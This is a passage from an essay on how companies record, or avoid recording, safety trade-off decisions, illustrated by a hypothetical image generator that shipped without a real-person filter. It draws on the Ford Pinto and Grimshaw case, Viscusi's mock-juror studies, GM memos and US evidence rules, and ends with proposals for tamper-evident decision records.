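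But the same record makes it less likely that the company wanted the images, because the chief executive set a date for turning the filter on and a number of complaints that would bring the date forward. An investigator can check whether the company kept to both. If the filter came on by 4 April, the company followed its plan. If it was still off in September, after sixty complaints, the plan looks like a pretence, or at best something everybody forgot.

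Suppose the company had written only this: "Real-person filter not ready. Quality concerns. Moved to post-launch. Approved." A reader can't tell whether the concern was the 4% of bad requests the filter let through or the 3% of lawful ones it blocked. The note also gives no estimate of the harm, no date for finishing the work, and no name. An accuser who calls "quality concerns" an excuse and a defender who calls it an engineer's honest doubt are both guessing.

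The earlier calculation took the missing filter into account and gave an 8% chance that the company wanted the abuse, a 61% chance that it accepted the risk and a 31% chance that it didn't appreciate the risk. Suppose the chance of writing the full record, and then turning the filter on by the promised date, is 5% for a company that wanted the abuse, 40% for one that accepted the risk and 10% for one that didn't appreciate it. Seeing the company do both would lower the probability that it wanted the abuse to about 1% and raise the probability that it accepted the risk to almost 90%. The short note might be equally likely from all three kinds of company, in which case it would leave the earlier probabilities unchanged.

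### What developers already have to write down

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed documentation rules, though lawmakers have postponed many of them. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must keep a technical file with signed and dated test reports, the reasons for key design choices, and decisions about "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements. Most image generators are not high-risk under the Act.

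Providers of general-purpose models have a shorter list, but it also includes the reasons for key design choices. A company could argue that leaving out a separate filter isn't a choice about the model's design. In both cases the authorities can ask for the file, but the public can't. For the most powerful models, the EU's code of practice also requires signatories to explain why they consider the remaining large-scale risks acceptable, and to describe foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold.

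Makers of medical devices follow an international standard, ISO 14971. For each hazard, the maker looks first for a safer design, then for a protective feature such as an alarm, and only then relies on warnings. The maker must record the measures it chose and check that they work. If it decides that reducing the risk further isn't practicable, it must weigh the device's benefits against the remaining risk. A reader can sometimes infer from this weighing that the maker rejected a measure, but the standard doesn't require a list of rejected measures with a reason for each.

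System cards, the reports that AI developers publish about new models, are weaker still on this point. They describe tests and the safeguards a developer installed. The developer mostly chooses what else to include and doesn't have to mention safeguards it rejected.

None of these rules clearly requires a company to give a reason for every measure it rejects, although a British company that must show its risk is as low as reasonably practicable comes close to needing one. Kierans and colleagues want the American standards agency NIST to add "transparent documentation of risk trade-off decisions and their rationale" to its AI risk framework. The framework is voluntary, but they argue that a court could still use it to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

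### The Pinto memo

Company lawyers could object that writing down a trade-off invites punishment. The usual example is the Ford Pinto. In the popular version, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair, and knowingly sold a car that was a fire hazard.

The Ford memo was real, and it did compare $137.5 million for a design change with about $50 million in benefits, valuing each life at $200,000. But Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that most of the story around it was wrong. Ford's analysts wrote it in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years. They wrote it for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, about a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. The cost estimate assumed $11 per vehicle for some 12.5 million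 cars and light trucks from every manufacturer. Schwartz traced the $200,000 figure to NHTSA.

The mistakes have lasted. Almost a decade after Schwartz's article, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still describes the memo as a decision not to make an $11 change to each Pinto. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2015) correctly connects the memo to rollovers, but he says that Ford took the $200,000 figure from typical court awards and that the plaintiffs used the memo in court. By other accounts, the judge in *Grimshaw* excluded it from evidence.

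The jury in that case had other documents. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a vice-president chaired a meeting in April 1971 where managers discussed a report on how much Ford would save by delaying even minimal repairs to fuel systems. Ford's engineers recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to install protection that cost $4 to $8 a car. Six months after the meeting, Ford built the Pinto in which Lilly Gray suffered fatal burns and 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw suffered disfiguring ones. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of crash tests, testified that Ford's top managers knew of the danger when they decided to go ahead. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

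An appeal court has to read the evidence in favour of the side that won at trial, so its account isn't neutral. Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford Pinto’*, from a blog that campaigns against excessive lawsuits, complains that the judge excluded evidence that the Pinto was safer than other small cars and no more likely to explode. But Schwartz, who wasn't trying to defend the myth about the Pinto, found that part of it held up. A stronger bumper, a smoother axle housing and a reinforced rear would have cost about $9 in total, and he thought it plausible that Ford rejected them because of the price, knowing that more people would die.

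The Pinto is therefore a poor example of a company punished for careful analysis. The most damaging documents in *Grimshaw* showed that managers knew of a danger and a cheap remedy, which is what a decision record ought to show. The famous memo better illustrates the danger of circulating records without their context. Nobody who knew its date, its purpose and the vehicles it covered could have mistaken it for the decision to sell the Pinto.

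### Viscusi's mock jurors

Better evidence for the objection comes from Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis*, published in 2000, in which 489 people eligible for jury service considered a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, the company had not spent the $40 million, or $400 a car, that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Each person read one version of what the company had done beforehand, then decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. A follow-up study with 206 people tested two more versions.

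| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Weighed the cost, valuing each life at the $800,000 court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Weighed the cost, using the regulator's value of $3 million a life | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an engineer's analysis (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Weighed the cost, and showed that similar studies had led to other safety improvements (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

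The company that put the highest value on life received the largest penalty. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million gave people a starting figure that they felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. Explaining what such studies were for lowered the median penalty to that of a company that had done no analysis, but no further.

That should worry an honest record-keeper, but it doesn't show that having no analysis on record is safe, since 85% of people wanted to punish the company that had analysed nothing. The participants also read a short summary and decided without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. MacCoun points out that experiments like this can show that a bias exists but are a bad way to measure it in real trials.

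MacCoun also doubts Viscusi's suggestion that hindsight explains the results, because everyone in the experiment knew about the deaths, whichever version they read. He thinks people may reject trading lives for money, and a disagreement about values isn't a mistake in reasoning. The participants had a reasonable case on the facts they were given, since saving each life would have cost $4 million, only a third more than the regulator's $3 million. Under the British rule of gross disproportion, the company would probably have had to make the change.

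A judge might react differently from a jury. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors about risk than ordinary citizens. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which concluded that thorough governance records can significantly reduce a company's liability. So a written record may help a company with the professionals who settle and insure most claims, but may hurt it in the few cases that reach a jury.

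Real verdicts are hard to interpret. In 1973 a General Motors engineer, Edward Ivey, calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet used his memo against the company, saying that a safer tank position would have cost $8.59. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which a judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. One juror said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." But Ivey had valued a life at $200,000. Viscusi calculates that at $7 million a life, the benefit would have been about $77 a car, so a sound analysis would have favored moving the tank. Cases like this also reach a jury only when a company rejected a safeguard and somebody was hurt, so juries don't see the studies that led to a repair.

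GM later discouraged its staff from writing frankly. In an internal memo, it told them to avoid "judgment words" in reports, including "dangerous", "defect", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". Officials classed a faulty ignition switch that could shut off a moving car as a matter of customer "convenience". GM itself linked the switch to 13 deaths. It commissioned a 315-page report on the affair, in which Viscusi found no sign of a safety study. Using the government's value of $9.1 million a life, he estimates that preventing those deaths was worth $118 million, while a recall would have cost about $100 million. He blames the earlier lawsuits for GM's silence, though he concedes that nobody has established the link.

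### Later repairs, lawyers and deleted messages

American law does protect one kind of honesty about safety. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* reproduces, stops a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. Without it, a company might leave a danger alone for fear that fixing it would look like a confession. If the image company turns its filter on after a woman complains, she can't offer that as proof that it should have been on before. (Viscusi's participants knew that the carmaker had changed its later designs, which a real federal jury might never have heard.)

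A court may still admit the later measure for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness, or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. If the company's lawyer claims that no filter could have worked, the woman can reply that the company installed one a month later.

The rule also protects only what a company does after the injury. According to an official note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), it doesn't cover measures taken after the product's design or manufacture but before the event that caused the harm. Suppose the company turns the filter on for its website in April but forgets its phone app, and in May a user of the app makes a fake nude of a woman. She can use the website's filter, the test results and the decision record as evidence, because all three predate her injury. Courts disagree about whether the rule covers an internal investigation into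 what went wrong. In California state courts, the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability claims.

A company that can't rely on Rule 407 may claim legal privilege, which keeps a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court if they are for legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers, but protects only the communication, not the facts. The image company could withhold a lawyer's opinion on how a jury would see the launch, but it couldn't hide the 40% figure by copying a lawyer into the email. A company also usually can't show the jury the helpful part of a privileged record and withhold the rest.

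The campaign group EWG says that the Ford Bronco II tended to roll over, and that Ford ordered engineers to "sanitize" documents about the vehicle before collecting them. According to EWG, Ford collected 113 documents, 53 of which later disappeared from its legal office.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to keep relevant records. If it gets rid of electronic ones to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, or can decide the case against the company. If it was only careless, the judge can do no more than remedy the harm to the other side. In the games company Epic's lawsuit against Google, which Google lost in 2023, the judge found that Google had let staff messages delete themselves after 24 hours, and allowed the jurors to infer that the missing messages would have hurt its case. Destroying records to obstruct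 a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

There is no general penalty for never having written anything down. A manager who deletes a test report may go to prison, and one who files an honest record may give a plaintiff her best evidence, but one who decides everything in conversation leaves little to find. The law therefore rewards managers for keeping decisions off the record, which makes those decisions harder to judge fairly.

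### Making honest records safer to keep

Viscusi proposes a limited legal protection for a company's safety analysis. The company would have to use the government's method and value of a life. If a safety feature failed that test, the company could show the analysis to the jury, but the plaintiff couldn't introduce it separately. If the feature passed and the company still left it out, the analysis wouldn't be protected.

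The image company would gain nothing from this proposal, which is a point in its favour, because the company's filter easily passes a cost-benefit test on any plausible estimate of the harm. But there is no official value for the harm of appearing in a fake nude, so a less scrupulous company could earn protection by choosing a low one. It would be simpler to let the jury see the record and tell it not to punish the company just for weighing costs, but Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reports that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

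A deeper problem with protecting good-faith analysis is that punitive damages depend heavily on what the managers knew, and a good decision record proves what they knew. A court can't disregard that record without losing the evidence that separates recklessness from an honest mistake. As a compromise, US federal law has since 2005 kept certain safety analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist organisations out of most lawsuits, while leaving patients' medical records available. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's later study of its failures, but not the test results and reasons it had before the launch.

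The other approach is to put developers who keep no records at a legal disadvantage. A law could require developers to record, before launch, their decision about any safeguard they have built and tested. If a developer had no such record, the law could let a court presume that it knew its own test results. Developers would then be safer keeping an honest record than keeping none, even if the record was embarrassing.

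A company could not rewrite its reasons to look better after a scandal if it had deposited the record on launch day with an independent archive that opened it only for a court or a regulator. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, would provide much of the same benefit. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different code, so anyone can later check that the record is the original. But the company could fingerprint two records, one cautious and one confident, and reveal whichever suited it. An archive that numbers every entry and shows how many exist would prevent that.

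Regulators can ask questions while the product is still on sale. Viscusi suggests that carmakers file their analyses with the Department of Transportation, which could review and approve them. But if the regulator has too few experts to find a bad assumption, a company could cite the approval to avoid blame.

None of this helps if the record was false from the start. Employees are the most likely to know that it was, such as the engineer who watched a manager change "5,000 requests" to "a handful". California's SB 53 protects certain staff at frontier developers, but only if they report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law. The engineer would have to rely on the state's general protection for employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal.

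| Remedy | Self-serving records | Trade secrets | Small and open-source developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited protection in court | Encourages them, unless a dishonest analysis loses its protection | Needs a separate court order to keep details private | Helps only those who can afford a formal analysis |
| Deposit with a third party | Prevents rewriting, but not a slanted original | Keeps them sealed until there is a dispute | Affordable if the archive is free |
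| Entries that cannot be altered | Same limits, and a company may keep several versions | Reveals only the fingerprint | Costs almost nothing |
| Regulator access | Lets an expert challenge the assumptions | Depends on the regulator's confidentiality rules | Burdensome unless small projects are exempt |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes lies that leave no trace on paper | Must allow staff to show secrets to the authorities | Useless to someone working alone |

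Companies can claim trade secrecy too broadly. Center for Auto Safety's *Ford pushes to seal memos on vehicle roof strength* reports that the regulator temporarily removed papers about the Ford Explorer's roof from its public files after Ford said they contained trade secrets, although lawyers had already used the same papers at a trial. The image company might deserve secrecy for the details of how its filter recognises a face, but not for the fact that the filter cuts the success rate from 40% to 4%. For the documents it covers, SB 53 sensibly requires a developer that blacks out a passage to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and to keep the full version for five years.

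The EU lets small developers use a simplified form of the technical file for high-risk systems. It also exempts most open-source general-purpose models from technical documentation, unless they pose large-scale risks. The exemption spares volunteers a lot of paperwork, but it covers models that developers can't recall, and a record would be especially useful for those.

A volunteer can fill in the ten rows of the decision record without a consultant, writing "not tested" where that is true. Contributors to many open-source projects already argue about such choices in public, with names, dates and objections on record. If one of these projects released an image generator without a filter, an outsider might learn more about the reasons from that discussion than from a large company's system card.
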